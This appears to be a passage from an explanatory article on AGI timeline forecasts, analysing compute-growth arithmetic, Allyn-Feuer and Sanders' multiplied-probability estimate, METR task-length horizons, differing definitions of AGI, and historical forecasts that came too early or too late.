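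Even with a corrected growth rate, the required amount could still be wrong. Researchers can measure growth every year, but they can't check a figure such as 10³⁴ until somebody builds an AGI or passes that amount without producing one. Faster growth does make an error in that figure shift the date less. If the true figure is a thousand times higher, the date is about three years later when growth is 10.7-fold a year, and more than five years later when it is 3.6-fold.

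Astral Codex Ten says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that current views range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This range is too narrow to describe expert opinion, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a conditional median of 2050 in the same year.

### Ten steps multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write, "We agree AGI is possible", but put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. To count, the AI must meet the low cost in their definition, and companies must have deployed it on a large scale. They list ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones happen.

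| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| People invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
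| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Multiplying many probabilities often gives a small answer, even when no step looks unlikely. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that their framework is "almost fated to produce low odds". But the multiplication is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps and AGI requires every step.

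The first condition matters because the steps may depend on the same facts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI needs little computation. If it does, it will certainly be cheap and there will certainly be enough chips. Otherwise both steps fail. Each step then has a 50% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is also 50%, not the 25% you would get by multiplying the two. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they allowed for this, and that their 46% estimate for chips and electricity would be much lower if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps succeeded.

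Their last five steps are harder to defend. If cheap AGI, good robots and enough chips and electricity all exist by 2043, then wars, pandemics and depressions evidently didn't prevent them. A government might still ban their use, but the chance of avoiding derailment in that case should be well above 38%, the product of these five steps' probabilities. That figure makes sense only if the first five probabilities describe a world in which nothing derails progress.

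The step about cost matters even more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵. At 2020 prices, V100 chips that lasted three years would cost about $4 an hour for 10¹⁵ operations a second and about $4 million an hour for 10²¹, not counting electricity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for an AGI that needs far less computation than a brain, but starting from such a high estimate makes a cost below $25 an hour look difficult to reach.

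The next table makes three changes to their calculation, one after another.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Leave out the five derailment steps | 1.1% |
| Also leave out robots, as a definition limited to non-physical work would | 1.8% |
| Also raise the cost step from 16% to 80% | 8.8% |

The last change illustrates what a much lower estimate of the brain's computation might justify, and is not a considered forecast. It shows that the low answer depends heavily on the definition and on how much computation the brain does, which is uncertain.

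### Task length, AI research and money

Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on measurements of AI systems. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a software task would take a human expert and how often an AI system completes it. A system's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the system completes 80% of the time.

When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the experts' year-end forecast. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028.

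If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d),

where H₀ is the starting value. Getting from 3.1 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 5.75 doublings. With a doubling every four months, that would happen in the spring of 2028. With a doubling every year, it would take until early 2032.

Even a perfect extrapolation of this trend wouldn't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows what task length would be enough. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI could begin to seriously speed up its own development once it can handle tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months. METR's tasks also have clear tests of success, which much human work lacks.

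AI could speed up AI research, making progress faster than the past trend suggests. How much faster depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If AI makes 80% of the research ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged, a project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28% of its former time, so progress is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, progress would be only five times as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish or for factories to make chips could limit progress in the same way.

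Spending, however, can't keep multiplying for long. A training budget of $1 billion that grew 2.5-fold a year would pass $300 billion, about 1% of the United States' annual output, in just over six years. After that, computation could grow only as fast as chips became cheaper and the economy expanded. Someone who thinks progress depends mainly on computation should therefore expect the yearly chance of AGI to fall if AGI hasn't arrived by the time spending levels off.

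### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters often mean different events by "AGI". The AI Futures Project forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's original model relied on METR's time horizons. Metaculus, a website that combines many users' predictions, has two questions about general AI, one with stricter criteria than the other. Its users have usually expected AI to meet the stricter criteria several years after the easier ones.

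| Forecast | What has to exist | What is not required |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | An AI that the leading company values above its human software engineers | Work other than coding |
| Metaculus, harder question | One system that can pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car | Low cost, or competence in most jobs |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human cost | Physical work |
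| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, on a large scale | Very little |

One person could, without contradiction, expect an automated coder by 2030, AGI as the institute defines it around 2050, and the automation of nearly all physical work later than that. These forecasts would seem to conflict if we compared only their dates.

Forecasters also change their minds quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked researchers who regularly update their AGI forecasts. It treated AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 after Anthropic's rapid progress. It is sensible to update on evidence, but reversals within months suggest that the evidence doesn't yet support a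 precise date.

### Past forecasts that were too early or too late

People who were right that a machine could do something have often been badly wrong about when. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of 10⁹ would imitate a person so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. He was right about the storage. Taken as binary digits, 10⁹ is 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of an ordinary personal computer in 2000. But no program met his standard convincingly until the language models of the 2020s.

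Herbert Simon was even more optimistic. In 1957 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years after their deadline.

That same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at the board game Go. The game looked hard because it has far more possible positions than chess, and the best programs of the time were weak. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its developers had trained neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, so the program didn't have to search through every possibility.
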